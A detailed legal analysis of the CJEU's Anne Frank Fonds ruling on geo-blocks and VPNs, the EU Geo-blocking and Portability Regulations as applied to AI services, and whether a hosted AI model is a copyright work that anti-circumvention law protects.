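The CJEU started from *VG Bild-Kunst*, its 2021 judgment on websites that display works hosted on other sites. That judgment held that an owner who puts a work on an open website consents to every internet user seeing it, even through somebody else's site. An owner who wants a smaller audience has to restrict access with effective technological measures, because other people need to be able to tell which audience the owner has agreed to.

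Advocate General Szpunar applied the same idea to national borders in *Grand Production* in October 2022. An advocate general advises the CJEU before it rules, but the Court need not follow the advice. A Serbian platform had a licence to stream a broadcaster's shows in Serbia and Montenegro and geo-blocked them elsewhere, but viewers in Austria could get around the block with a VPN (Ó Fathaigh, 2023, *AG Opinion on liability of streaming platforms and use of VPNs*). Szpunar thought the platform was not communicating the shows to the Austrian public. He reasoned that otherwise every communication on the internet would be worldwide and nobody could license works by territory. He made an exception for a platform that deliberately used an ineffective block to let foreign viewers in. The CJEU never ruled on the case, because the Austrian court withdrew its questions.

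### Why a block can be "effective" when people get past it

Article 6(3) of the directive defines a technological measure as any technology that, in normal operation, "is designed to prevent or restrict acts" the rightholder has not authorised. The measure is "effective" if rightholders control the use of a work through an access control or a protection process, such as encryption, "which achieves the protection objective". Taken literally, those last words would exclude any measure that someone has already circumvented, so the law would protect only measures that hardly need its help.

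In *Anne Frank Fonds*, the CJEU recorded as common ground that the geo-block was a technological measure. The parties never tested the point, so a later defendant could try to contest it. That would be difficult, because the Court's answer to the first two questions depends on that classification.

The dispute was over the word "effective". The CJEU repeated its position from *Nintendo v PC Box*, a 2014 case about games consoles, that effectiveness need not be absolute and that a court should judge it by whether the measure is proportionate. The measure must be suitable for preventing unauthorised acts and go no further than necessary. The court must consider whether another measure would protect the owner about as well while interfering less with people who need no permission, and what each would cost. It must also consider developments in technology, ways around the measure, and the fact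 that copyright is territorial. Section 1201 in the United States defines effectiveness without this balancing.

The Court thought a state-of-the-art geo-block would pass this test, because in principle it closes the site to people in countries where the works are still in copyright. The possibility of using a VPN could not "in itself and in all circumstances" be decisive. The Court worried that otherwise no publisher in Belgium could put the manuscripts on an open website without infringing Dutch copyright, and the Fonds would in effect control publication in a country where it no longer has any rights. Izyumenko points out that the longest copyright term in any member state could then become the term for the whole EU.

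The CJEU accepted that library terminals or password-protected accounts might have kept Dutch readers out more reliably, but held that the publishers did not have to use them. Those measures would have denied Belgians free and open access to works in the public domain in Belgium.

This argument is harder to apply to a film service. Films are usually still in copyright throughout the EU and subscribers already log in with a password, so a stricter check wouldn't deprive anyone of free access to a public-domain work. A court might therefore expect stricter checks from a streaming service before calling its geo-block effective. The CJEU also limited its conclusions to "a situation such as that at issue", and said that ways around a measure can make it ineffective unless other factors outweigh the risk. But a well-maintained geo-block on a film service probably wouldn't fail merely because VPNs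 exist, since the Court said effectiveness need not be absolute.

The Court didn't explain what makes a geo-block "state of the art". Many services block addresses they know belong to VPN companies, and it is unclear whether publishers now have to do the same. Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court in this case, thought that publishers should regularly look for new ways around their blocks and add measures if necessary. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *AG Szpunar's Opinion in Grand Production* had suggested that VPN services in small countries should be few and easy to detect, so a national court might find that an operator had an implied contractual duty to filter them. Wolf Theiss' *Anne Frank Fonds (CJEU Case C-788/24)* advises publishers to test their blocks periodically and keep records of attempts to get around them.

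The Dutch Supreme Court must decide whether the Anne Frank block meets the standard, and does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. The publishers could still lose, though both lower courts thought their efforts reasonable and the CJEU's guidance favours them.

### The green box

The CJEU held, however, that the declaration visitors had to make "cannot be described as 'effective'" because it depends entirely on whether the visitor answers honestly. Rantos had thought that even non-technical deterrents could add to a block's overall effectiveness. Wolf Theiss expects the Court's view to matter outside copyright too, for instance in age checks that rely on the user's word.

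It also matters for regional restrictions based on who owns a company. An AI provider that only asks a customer to confirm that no Chinese firm controls it relies on the same kind of declaration. Even if the provider could show that the question controlled access to a copyright work, a customer who lied would not have circumvented an effective technological measure on the CJEU's reasoning, though the lie may still break a contract.

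### Sites with no geo-block, and sites outside the EU

The CJEU avoided a direct answer to the Dutch court's first question. In trade mark and database cases, the court asks whether a website "targets" a country, for example through its language. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Targeting the Right Question*, published before the judgment, urged the court to apply the same test to communication to the public. Otherwise, the post argued, libraries and archives would have to pay for geo-blocks to comply with foreign copyright laws they may not know about, and some would publish nothing.

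Instead the Court held that a publisher who knows, or ought to know, that a work is still in copyright in one member state infringes that copyright unless it takes effective measures to keep people there out. Smith (2026), in *Copyright, Targeting and Geo-Blocking*, objects that this comes close to subjecting a website to a country's law merely because people there can open it. He adds that it is unclear whether the rule applies to websites outside the EU. British courts, which are not bound by the CJEU's new judgment, do use a targeting test. The Court of Appeal applied it to communication to the public in *TuneIn* in 2021. Izyumenko thinks the main advantage of the CJEU's approach is that national judges can apply it more easily than an open-ended inquiry into which countries a publisher was targeting, but she leaves open whether it is preferable in every context.

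A separate EU law, the Geo-blocking Regulation, governs whether a business may turn customers away because of their country, and the judgment has no bearing on that question.

### VPN companies

If the Dutch Supreme Court finds that the block was not state of the art, the publishers will have communicated the manuscripts to the Dutch public. On the third question, the CJEU held that the VPN company would not be responsible instead, even if it knows that some customers use its service to reach works without permission. The right of communication requires an "indispensable role" in giving people access to a work, and the Court found that such a company does not play one. It described VPNs as "lawful technical tools which users may legitimately use".

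Rantos would have made an exception for a company that "actively encouraged the unlawful use" of its service, according to TorrentFreak's *Adviser of EU's Highest Court Backs VPN Neutrality*. The CJEU neither adopted nor rejected that exception. A VPN company that advertises access to foreign films has another reason to be careful, since Article 6(2) of the directive requires member states to act against services promoted as a means of circumvention. The Dutch court had not asked about Article 6(2), and the CJEU did not discuss it.

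A court can also order a VPN company to block content without holding the company liable for infringement. Lewis Silkin's *Geo-blocking, VPNs and copyright* (2026) reports that LaLiga, the Spanish football league, obtained an order requiring two VPN companies to block streams of its matches that were not licensed for Spain. According to TorrentFreak's *EU's Top Court*, French courts have used the country's Sports Code to order VPN companies to block pirate sites, and the companies are contesting those orders.

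### Can the viewer be liable under Article 6(1)?

If a geo-block is effective, neither the publisher nor the VPN company communicates the work to readers who get past it, and those readers don't communicate it to the public either. In *VPNs, Copyright Territoriality, and Why Borders Still Matter Online*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Izyumenko took Rantos's opinion to imply that access through a VPN does not by itself infringe the right of communication. Downloading or storing the work might infringe the separate right of reproduction, and getting past the block is a matter for Article 6.

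Article 6(1) requires member states to provide "adequate legal protection against the circumvention of any effective technological measures" by a person who knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that she is circumventing one. (Computer programs have a separate rule.) *Anne Frank Fonds* supports a simple argument that this covers a reader who uses a VPN to get past a geo-block. A geo-block is a technological measure, and it is effective if it is state of the art. The CJEU repeatedly described getting past one with a VPN as circumvention. A reader who turns on a VPN for that purpose knows what she is doing. On the Anne Frank site, she has also clicked a green box below a warning about circumvention, and that declaration is good evidence of knowledge, though it may be useless for blocking access.

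One weakness is that the CJEU took the word "circumvent" from the Dutch court's questions. It did not have to consider whether someone who presents a Belgian IP address has bypassed the check or satisfied it, a question that is also undecided in Australia. The Court's wording is not a ruling on the point, but a national judge would probably be reluctant to hold that a VPN user does not circumvent a geo-block when the CJEU says throughout its judgment that she does.

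The reader could also point out that the publishers installed the block, not the Fonds, which owns the Dutch copyright. Article 6(3) refers to measures through which rightholders control the use of a work, but the publishers installed this one to avoid infringing the Fonds' copyright. The CJEU relied on an analogy with owners who restrict access to their own works, which makes sense when the question is which readers the publishers meant to reach. It is less obvious that this makes the block a measure of the Fonds' own, which it could enforce against readers after arguing in court that the block was inadequate. Streaming services usually avoid this difficulty because, like the Serbian platform, they geo-block on behalf of those who license the films to them.

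A more technical objection, which is probably wrong, is that no unauthorised act follows when the reader gets past the block. A technological measure must be designed to restrict acts that need the rightholder's permission, and reading is not one of them. Communication to the public is, but the CJEU held that no such communication takes place in the Netherlands if the block is effective. However, the definition depends on what a measure is designed to do in normal operation, and a geo-block is designed to prevent an unauthorised communication in the blocked country. Article 6(1) also does not expressly require the person who circumvents a measure to go on to infringe copyright.

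Directives bind member states rather than private individuals, so a rightholder would have to sue the reader under the national law that implements Article 6. Jenkins (2026) writes in *‘You can't always get what you want' from a borderless VPN-driven internet*, a commentary on Rantos's opinion, that the member state is responsible for taking "positive action" against those who infringe the protection. Countries have some choice over remedies, and "adequate legal protection" need not mean prosecuting readers, but they have less choice over what the directive's terms mean. The CJEU's press release, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026), notes that the Court's rulings bind other national courts that face a similar issue.

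Proportionality and freedom of information helped the publishers, but they would help a Dutch reader less. The Court was protecting people in countries where the manuscripts are out of copyright, and it accepted that the Fonds could prevent free access to them in the Netherlands until its copyright ended. A reader who consulted a historical document, kept no copy and avoided no payment could still argue that heavy damages would be disproportionate. That argument seems more likely to limit the remedy than to change the definition of circumvention, and it would be weaker for someone who wanted to watch a film from another country's catalogue.

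No rightholder in the EU is known to have sued someone merely for viewing geo-blocked material through a VPN, so a viewer's practical risk is low. The absence of cases does not show that viewing is lawful, however. For licensed video, the argument that Article 6(1) covers the viewer is now fairly strong. It is stronger than the equivalent argument in Australia because the CJEU has accepted that a geo-block can be an effective measure. The argument is more doubtful for the Anne Frank edition, since the publishers imposed the block to respect someone else's copyright.

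### Denmark's proposed ban

In late 2025 the Danish government proposed a bill that expressly covered viewers. It would have banned using VPNs "to access media content which would otherwise not be available in Denmark" or to get around blocks on illegal websites (Barrett, 2025, *Denmark drops plan to restrict use of VPNs*). The bill would have amended the Copyright Act and the Act on Radio and Television Broadcasting (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Culture announced removal of virtual proxy networks restrictions*).

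TechRadar's *Denmark scraps controversial VPN ban proposal after public backlash* reports that digital rights advocates condemned the proposal. Much of the trouble was the drafting. According to SlashGear's *Denmark's Proposed VPN Ban Had Experts Sounding The Alarm Bell*, the government wanted wording that would also cover future technologies, but the result did not clearly separate illegal streaming from ordinary uses of a VPN, such as protecting personal data on public Wi-Fi or reaching a lawful service while away from home. On 15 December 2025 the culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, removed the VPN section from the bill, saying that he did not support making VPNs illegal and had never proposed it.

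The Danish government's proposal of a ban is weak evidence that existing law didn't already cover viewers who bypass geo-blocks. Governments often legislate to remove doubt, and this ban would also have covered people who evade website blocks, which are different from a publisher's own geo-block. Dropping the section left Denmark's existing anti-circumvention rules in place, and seven months later the CJEU made it easier to apply such rules to a geo-block.

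## Do EU digital-market rules limit geo-blocking, and do they cover AI services?

A business that sells in one EU member state usually may not refuse a customer because she lives in another. The Geo-blocking Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2018/302 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2018) has imposed this duty since 3 December 2018. It excludes video completely and other copyright works in part, but a paid AI service probably fits neither exclusion. A provider that sells a feature in Germany would therefore have to sell it to a customer in Portugal too. If the provider keeps the feature out of the whole EU, the Regulation almost certainly doesn't help the customer. It doesn't authorize her to bypass the block herself in either case.

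### What a business may not do

Under Article 3, a trader may not block customers from its website or app because of their nationality, place of residence or, for firms, place of establishment. It also may not redirect them to another country's version without their consent. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, give IP tracking as an example of the technology traders use to block or redirect customers. Someone in Lisbon must be able to open a shop's German site and read its prices, but Article 3 doesn't oblige the shop to sell her anything.

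The duty to sell is in Article 4, which forbids a trader to refuse customers or apply different "general conditions of access" to them for the same reasons. The duty is limited for goods, because a shop that doesn't deliver to Portugal can make a Portuguese customer arrange her own transport. That limit doesn't apply to electronically supplied services, which are delivered over a network, run more or less automatically and could not exist without information technology. The recitals mention cloud services, website hosting, firewalls and search engines. A trader can still set different prices in different countries and advertise in only some of them, but it must let customers from elsewhere take the local offer.

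Under Article 5, a trader can choose which card brands to accept, but if it takes a German card of one brand and category, it can't refuse the Portuguese equivalent. This limits how far an AI provider can sort customers within the EU by their card's country of issue.

### Who counts as a customer

The Regulation protects consumers who are nationals of a member state or live in one, and firms established in one. They must be seeking the service within the EU and "for the sole purpose of end use". The trader can be based anywhere, so an American company operating in the EU has the same duties as a German one. The Regulation generally doesn't protect a tester who lives and works in Shanghai or London.

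According to the recitals, a customer who buys a service for "resale, transformation, processing, renting or subcontracting" is not an end user. That excludes much of the trade in AI models, because many firms buy API access to build a model into their own products. A research institute that prompts a model, even through the API, and publishes its findings is using the service itself. A commercial red-teaming firm is a harder case, because it sells a report based on the model's answers, which a provider might call processing. But according to the recitals, the limit exists to protect distribution arrangements between businesses, such as exclusive dealerships. A test report doesn't interfere with those, so the firm should probably count as an end user too.

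The Regulation might not protect public research institutes. It covers consumers and "undertakings" but doesn't define "undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is a body that carries on an economic activity. If a court used that definition, a state-funded laboratory that does only non-commercial research might not qualify, and it would then have less protection than a student who tests the same model as a hobby.

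Whether the ban applies also depends on why the provider refuses a customer. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes the French subsidiary of a Shanghai company because of where its owner is based, not because the subsidiary is established in France, so the ban probably doesn't apply.

A refusal based on nationality would be harder to defend. A Russian citizen living in Berlin is a customer under the Regulation, and its ban on refusals related to "nationality" isn't expressly limited to the nationalities of member states. A provider could reply that the Regulation addresses barriers between member states, and that a rule against Russians doesn't create one. The literal reading seems slightly stronger, but the question isn't settled.

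### When the law allows a refusal

A trader may block or refuse a customer when EU law, or a member state's law compatible with it, requires this. A trader that blocks its website for this reason must explain why in the language of the site. Advanced Television's *Unjustified geo-blocking still a problem* cites different age limits for buying alcohol as a legal difference that can justify a block. If a data-protection authority ordered an AI provider to stop serving people in one country, the provider could presumably rely on the same exception.

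A provider cannot justify refusing customers in one member state by citing general unease about European regulation. The EU's AI Act applies in every member state, so it would rarely be a reason to serve Germany but not Portugal. The Regulation does not list US export law as a justification, so a provider that refused one member state because of a US rule would have no defence under it. The provider would still be very unlikely to break US law instead.

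### Why video stayed out

The Regulation takes several exclusions from the 2006 Services Directive, including the one for audiovisual services, so Netflix has no duties even under Article 3. Other copyright services are only partly excluded. Article 4 does not apply to electronic services whose main feature is "access to and use of copyright protected works", and EUR-Lex's *Geo-Blocking* lists downloadable music, e-books, software and online games among these. A music service has to let a Portuguese customer open its German site, but it can refuse to sell her a German subscription.

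The reason is that producers sell rights country by country. As The Malta Independent's *Copyright without digital borders?* (2026) explains, copyright in the EU is still a bundle of national rights. A producer can sell a film's German rights to one service and its Portuguese rights to another. If the German service had to accept Portuguese subscribers, it would be showing them a film without the rights to do so. In Connect Europe's *Evaluation of Geo-blocking Regulation*, the telecoms industry argues that producers need to sell exclusive territories to raise money and manage risk. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for wider access to culture, replies that such blocks cost creators part of their audience and are particularly hard to justify when public money helped to pay for a work. Public funding is a good argument for opening up some programmes, but it doesn't answer the industry's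 argument about films that depend on private finance.

Little of this applies to AI, because a provider that trained its own model has usually not sold the Portuguese rights to anyone else, so it could serve Portugal without breaking a licence.

### Taking a subscription abroad

The Portability Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/1128 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), gives video subscribers a narrower right, which has applied since April 2018. A paid service must let a subscriber who is temporarily in another member state watch what she could watch at home, on the same number of devices and at no extra charge. Free services can choose whether to offer this.

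The Regulation avoids the licensing problem through the legal fiction that a subscriber's viewing takes place only in the country where she lives. If a subscriber who lives in Belgium watches a film in a Spanish hotel, the viewing counts as taking place in Belgium, so the service needs no Spanish licence. The aim was to leave territorial licensing as it was, according to a Kluwer Copyright Blog (2017) post.

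"Temporarily" means for "a limited period of time", and the Regulation sets no number of days. To stop people from subscribing in a country where they don't live, a paid service must check subscribers' residence when they sign up and when they renew. It may use no more than two kinds of evidence from a list that includes identity cards, payment details and utility bills. An IP check alone is not enough at sign-up or renewal. If the service later has reasonable doubts, it can use an IP check alone, but it may record only a yes-or-no result.

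A traveller covered by these rules doesn't need a VPN. But the rules protect only consumers, and they don't give someone who lives in Portugal the right to buy access to the German catalogue.

### Is an AI service mainly access to copyright works?

Neither regulation mentions generative AI, so whether they cover it depends on their wording. A paid chatbot is plainly an electronically supplied service, but its main feature determines whether Article 4 obliges the provider to sell it.

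A provider could argue that the exclusion applies because its model is software that subscribers pay to use. A 2023 European Parliament committee report supports this argument by counting "software provided on-line" among the excluded services. But cloud services and firewalls also run on copyrighted software, and the recitals list them as examples of services that Article 4 covers. If using software on somebody else's server were enough to trigger the exclusion, it would apply to those services too.

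The two lists make more sense if the exclusion is for services that supply a work for its own sake, such as online games. A person who pays for a chatbot wants an answer or working code, much as a search engine's customer wants results, and has little interest in the program that produces them. On this reading, a hosted model is not excluded. A provider that sold its model's weights as a download would have a better argument for being excluded, provided the weights are a copyright work, because that looks like selling software.

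Claiming the exclusion could also create new duties. The Portability Regulation defines the services it covers in almost the same words as the exclusion, so a provider that said its chatbot mainly gives access to a copyright work would probably have to let consumers keep using their paid subscriptions on trips within the EU.

### A feature sold in Germany but not in Portugal

Suppose a research firm in Lisbon wants to test a feature that lets a model operate a web browser. The provider sells it by monthly subscription to anyone in Germany, but its sign-up page rejects Portuguese addresses. The firm is an end user, the feature is an electronic service, and no law forbids its sale in Portugal. Article 4 should therefore entitle the firm to subscribe on the same terms and at the same price as customers in Germany.

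The provider might answer that it checks where people are, not where they live, and would also refuse a German on holiday in Lisbon. But the recitals describe the use of an IP address as possible indirect discrimination, because it can have the same effect as a rule about residence. The provider might instead say that it is launching the feature country by country. The Regulation makes no exception for a staged launch, though a delay of a few weeks would probably be over before any authority acted on a complaint.

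The firm's position is much weaker if the feature is in a private preview. Article 4 applies to terms that a trader offers to the public at large, not to contracts negotiated individually. A provider that invites a few German laboratories to test an unreleased model under separate contracts doesn't have to invite a Portuguese one.

### A model withheld from the whole EU

Now suppose the provider sells a model in the United States but nowhere in the EU. The Lisbon firm could argue that the provider is refusing it because it is established in Portugal, which the wording of Article 4 forbids. But no German customer gets better treatment. The Regulation exists to remove barriers within the EU's internal market, and under its recitals a customer should get the same conditions as "a local customer". *Geo-blocking in the spotlight*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, likewise describes the ban as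 covering discrimination by residence or establishment "within the EU".

A provider that sells nothing in the EU has no duty under the geo-blocking rules, because it isn't operating there. A provider that sells its older models in the EU but withholds the newest is operating there, but a court would probably find no breach because it treats all 27 member states alike. Google's 2024 restriction on its free Gemini services followed this pattern, since it covered the whole European Economic Area.

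Selling a model in one EU member state creates a duty to customers in the other 26. A provider worried about the law in a single country may therefore find it safest to avoid this duty by leaving out the whole EU.

The Digital Markets Act of 2022 contains no general ban on regional restrictions. It regulates "gatekeepers", a small group of very large platform companies, and mostly concerns how they treat their users and the businesses that depend on them. It doesn't require them to launch a product in Europe. GRIP's *First DMA review finds positive impact, emphasizes enforcement and future compliance risks* reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, found the Act fit for purpose and signalled a focus on AI and cloud computing. That focus would not by itself oblige AI companies to offer a model in the EU.

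### What a refused customer can do

Under the Geo-blocking Regulation, each member state must name one body to enforce the rules and another to help consumers in disputes. National authorities can also use the EU's system for cross-border cooperation, but only when the customer is a consumer. The Lisbon firm would therefore have to rely on its own national authority, the provider's, or a court.

None of these routes involves a VPN. The Regulation prohibits traders from blocking customers, but it doesn't authorize customers to evade a block that breaches it. Article 1(5) leaves copyright law untouched and names the 2001 directive, which contains the ban on circumvention that *Anne Frank Fonds* made easier to apply to geo-blocks. A customer sued by a rightholder for circumvention could not defend herself just by arguing that the block was unlawful under a different law.

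The tester's contract with the provider might also forbid evasion. The Portability Regulation makes contrary terms unenforceable, even in a subscriber's own contract. The Geo-blocking Regulation has no equivalent for customers and voids only certain agreements that oblige a trader to turn away buyers who approach it unprompted. A national court might still decline to enforce a VPN ban that served only to maintain an unlawful block, but that argument is untested, and a tester who relied on it would risk her account. It is safer to complain and keep the refusal message as evidence.

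### The Commission's review and the 2026 proposals

The European Commission first reviewed the Regulation in November 2020 and found good consumer awareness and some early benefits. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU policies work in practice, was more critical in January 2025. It found progress, but customers still faced unjustified obstacles, and Armangau (2025) reports that it called for more uniform enforcement. According to Electron Libre, the auditors also wanted the Commission to assess by 2026 whether the Regulation should cover audiovisual content.

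The Commission opened a new evaluation of the Geo-blocking Regulation on 11 February 2025. MLex's *Traders in EU to see start of EU evaluation of Geo-blocking Regulation* (2025) reports that the issues included whether to extend the rules to copyright content, including video. A consultation followed in October, and the Commission planned to adopt its report in the second quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU geo-blocking rules open for feedback ahead of 2026 overhaul* (2025). As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed any change to the Regulation's scope. If it removed the exclusion for copyright services, a provider could no longer avoid Article 4 by arguing that its model is a copyright work.

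The Commission is also working on "territorial supply constraints", practices that stop retailers from buying products in one country and selling them in another (Hausfeld, *European Commission calls for evidence in relation to Territorial Supply Constraints*). National leaders pressed for action again in October, according to Van Rompaey (2026, *European Council wants to eliminate procurement barriers (once again)*). That work concerns goods such as groceries and is unlikely to affect AI subscriptions.

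Enforcement of the geo-blocking rules may change before their scope does. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission said that a possible new initiative would significantly strengthen the enforcement of consumer law, including against unjustified geo-blocking. On 11 November 2026 it proposed a new regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, part of a package described in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Benton's *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (2026) reports that companies could face fines of up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover under the enforcement reform. If the final law covers geo-blocking, as the present cooperation rules do, an AI provider would have a much stronger reason not to treat member states differently. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had yet to take positions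 when the Commission published the package.

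## Is a hosted AI model a copyright work that a location check protects?

Parts of a hosted AI model are copyright works, but a location check probably doesn't protect them in the sense that anti-circumvention law requires. The provider owns copyright in its software, but a user who gets past the check still can't read or copy it. The trained weights also stay on the server, and may not be a copyright work. The answers the user receives usually have no human author. The provider's best argument comes from *MDY v Blizzard*, a 2010 American case in which the judges treated the experience of playing an online game as a protected work. No known decision extends that reasoning to a chatbot.

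### From the text box to the server

A prompt typed into a chatbot's website passes through several pieces of software. The interface sends it to the provider's servers, where filters may screen it for dangerous requests. Serving code then uses the model's trained weights to calculate an answer and sends it back.

The interface is the only software the user receives. Her browser downloads the page's code, text and graphics, and copyright protects whatever is original in them. If a geo-block stops the page from loading, it controls access to that material. A provider could base a claim on this, although hardly anyone uses a VPN just to see the interface. The claim would be weaker if the provider showed the page to everyone and refused people only at sign-up. It wouldn't work against a tester who used the API, which returns data without an interface.

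Some filters are ordinary programs, and others are small models with their own weights. A tester can learn how a filter behaves from refusals, but she doesn't get a copy of it. She may be able to get a copy of the system prompt, the written instructions that a provider places before each conversation. These can run to many pages, so they are probably a literary work, and testers sometimes get a model to repeat them. But a user in a supported country would also have to get the model to repeat them, so the location check doesn't keep the instructions secret.

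The code that serves a hosted model has the clearest claim to copyright. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) explains that the law can protect such code as a computer program, though not the underlying algorithm. Remote users make this code run but never see it, and that includes a paying customer in California who has passed every check.

### Are trained weights a copyright work?

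Engineers choose a model's data, design and training method, and an automated process then adjusts the billions of numbers that make up its weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights therefore probably lack the human authorship that American copyright requires. The US Copyright Office has compared prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist", and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison could apply equally to training, where people make only high-level decisions.

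The opposite argument is that those decisions are creative enough. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* treats this as an open question. A provider might compare itself to the editor of an anthology, who can own copyright in her selection of poems even if she wrote none of them. But readers can see the editor's selection in the anthology, while nobody can tell from a model's weights which training data the provider chose. Henderson and Lemley's position therefore seems stronger, at least under American law.

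The EU also has a separate right for databases in which the maker has invested substantially, and the 2001 directive's definition of a technological measure includes measures that protect this right. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, the weights would first have to qualify as a database, meaning a collection of independent materials that are systematically arranged and individually accessible. A single weight is hard to call independent because it means nothing without the others. In general, only makers established in the EU have this right, which is another obstacle for American providers.

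Weights may also contain other people's works. In November 2025 a Munich court held that fixing a work in a model's parameters counts as reproducing it, just after the UK's High Court had reached the opposite view in Getty Images' case against Stability AI (The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*). The High Court found that Stability's model had never copied or stored any copyright work (A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*). Neither country has settled the matter. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). In Germany, the Munich I Regional Court gave a preliminary ruling on 31 July 2026 in a case about Suno, a music generator, which *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) treats as a warning for AI companies.

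On the Munich view, there would be protected works behind the location check, but songwriters and publishers would own them. Section 1201 defines an access control as a measure that requires information or a process to be applied "with the authority of the copyright owner". A songwriter who is suing a provider for copying her lyrics has presumably not authorised its location check, so the check may not meet that definition for her work.

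Any copyright in the weights would be of little use against a remote user, because she never receives them. Someone who collects thousands of answers to train a rival model may reproduce much of the original's behaviour without copying its weights.

### Who is the author of an answer?

The US Copyright Office refuses to register works that a machine made on its own. *Artificial intelligence and copyright* records that the courts in Washington, DC, upheld that position. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge, *Thaler v Perlmutter* (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*), which left the lower courts' ruling in place without endorsing their reasoning.

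A person who contributes enough of her own expression to a model's output can still own copyright in it. If a red-teamer writes a short story and asks a model to correct the spelling, the story remains hers. Her copyright doesn't help the provider, because the location check would be restricting her access to her own work.

An answer can also repeat copyrighted text from the training data, but here too the copyright belongs to someone other than the provider. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* discusses a December 2025 ruling in which a New York judge let copyright owners pursue claims over allegedly infringing AI output.

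### Garage doors and printers

American courts have already heard cases in which companies used Section 1201 to protect something other than a copyright work. Chamberlain made garage door openers whose remote controls sent a constantly changing code, and Skylink sold a universal remote that also worked with them. Chamberlain argued that the code controlled access to the copyrighted software in its openers, and that Skylink was therefore selling a circumvention device.

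The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, rejected the claim in 2004. Jeweler (2004) explains in *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* that the court required the company to prove that Skylink's remote enabled people to infringe copyright or made infringement easier. In *Federal Circuit on the DMCA*, Kerr quotes the central holding that Section 1201 covers only access with a "reasonable relationship" to the protections that copyright otherwise gives. The judges feared that a manufacturer could otherwise add "a single copyrighted sentence" to any product, put a trivial lock on that sentence, and stop customers from using the product with a competitor's products.

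A provider that relied on its web page's code to control who may prompt its model would be doing something similar. Sending prompts and reading answers infringes no obvious right of the provider, so its claim would probably fail under *Chamberlain*. But the homeowners in that case had bought the software along with the opener, while a chatbot's users own no copy of the model. The case was also about a seller, and the judges said that people who use a device that facilitates infringement may be liable even if they don't infringe.

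In *Lexmark v Static Control*, also from 2004, a printer worked only if a chip on the toner cartridge passed an authentication check. Static Control sold chips that let other companies' cartridges pass. Lexmark claimed that the check controlled access to two programs. One was a very short program that estimated how much toner was left. The Sixth Circuit, whose opinion Justia reproduces, found that this program was probably not a copyright work, in which case Section 1201 didn't protect a lock on it.

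The other program ran the printer and was protected by copyright, but anyone who bought the printer could read the code from its memory. The judges compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

The provider of a hosted model keeps all its code on the server, so users have no unprotected route to it. The provider could therefore argue that *Lexmark* doesn't apply, and that the location check controls the only way to use the program. But someone who gets past the check can send the model questions and still can't reach the code, so the check isn't what protects it.

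The Sixth Circuit's second reason is more useful to a red-teamer. Copyright protects the code of a game or a film, and also the images and sounds it produces. Lexmark's program produced only signals to the motors and the paper feed, so a customer who ran it reached no protected expression. If a model's answers have no author, the model's code resembles Lexmark's in this respect. The similarity may not be decisive, since the court also relied on Lexmark's failure to hide its code. Judge Merritt wrote separately to make clear that a company couldn't win the next case just by hiding its code. He would have required proof that the defendant's purpose was piracy, but the court's main opinion didn't go that far.

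### The game that existed only on a server

*MDY v Blizzard* is better for providers. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played *World of Warcraft* for its owner. Blizzard, the game's maker, used a program called Warden to scan players' computers before they connected and remove any bots it found later. MDY changed Glider to avoid detection.

In the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the judges considered three layers of the game separately:

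- the program code on the player's hard drive;
- more than 400,000 individual images and sounds, such as a monster's roar;
- the "real-time experience" of travelling through the game's worlds and meeting other players.

Warden didn't control access to the code or to the individual images and sounds, because players had them on their own computers. But players could have the live experience only while connected to Blizzard's servers. The judges held that this experience was a copyright work, that Warden controlled access to it, and that MDY was liable for selling a tool that got past Warden.

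The Ninth Circuit also refused to follow *Chamberlain*. Glider's users infringed no copyright, but the court held that Section 1201 gives owners a separate right to control access, whether or not infringement follows. Its rulings bind the federal courts in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters.

### Does a chatbot session resemble that experience?

The provider's argument starts with the similarities between a chatbot and the game. A chatbot session, like the game, exists only while the user is connected to the company's servers, and a location check, like Warden's first scan, happens before the user connects. The provider has also designed how the model behaves, including its tone, what it refuses to do and how it structures its answers.

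The fact that users shape the conversation doesn't by itself show that a hosted model isn't a copyright work. According to Stanford CIS's (2009) account of the trial ruling, MDY argued that players controlled so much of the game that it wasn't a work of authorship. MDY lost on that point, and the Ninth Circuit relied on an earlier case which held that copyright can protect a game's display even if it depends partly on what the player does.

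The legislative history also somewhat helps the provider. The Ninth Circuit quoted a 1998 congressional committee report about works that users "borrow" over a network. One of the report's examples was people who buy a certain number of uses of expensive software, which is much like an API that charges by use. But the committee didn't say whether a customer who received only the software's results would have borrowed the software.

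A red-teamer's best reply is that people at Blizzard created the monsters, landscapes and sounds before anyone played the game. A player chooses the order in which she meets them, but they are still Blizzard's work. A chatbot's answer isn't stored anywhere before the user asks for it, and nobody at the provider composed it. If one user asks for a sonnet and another for a tax calculation, it is hard to identify a single work that both have experienced. A shared style across the answers isn't such a work, because copyright protects particular expression and not a general manner of writing.

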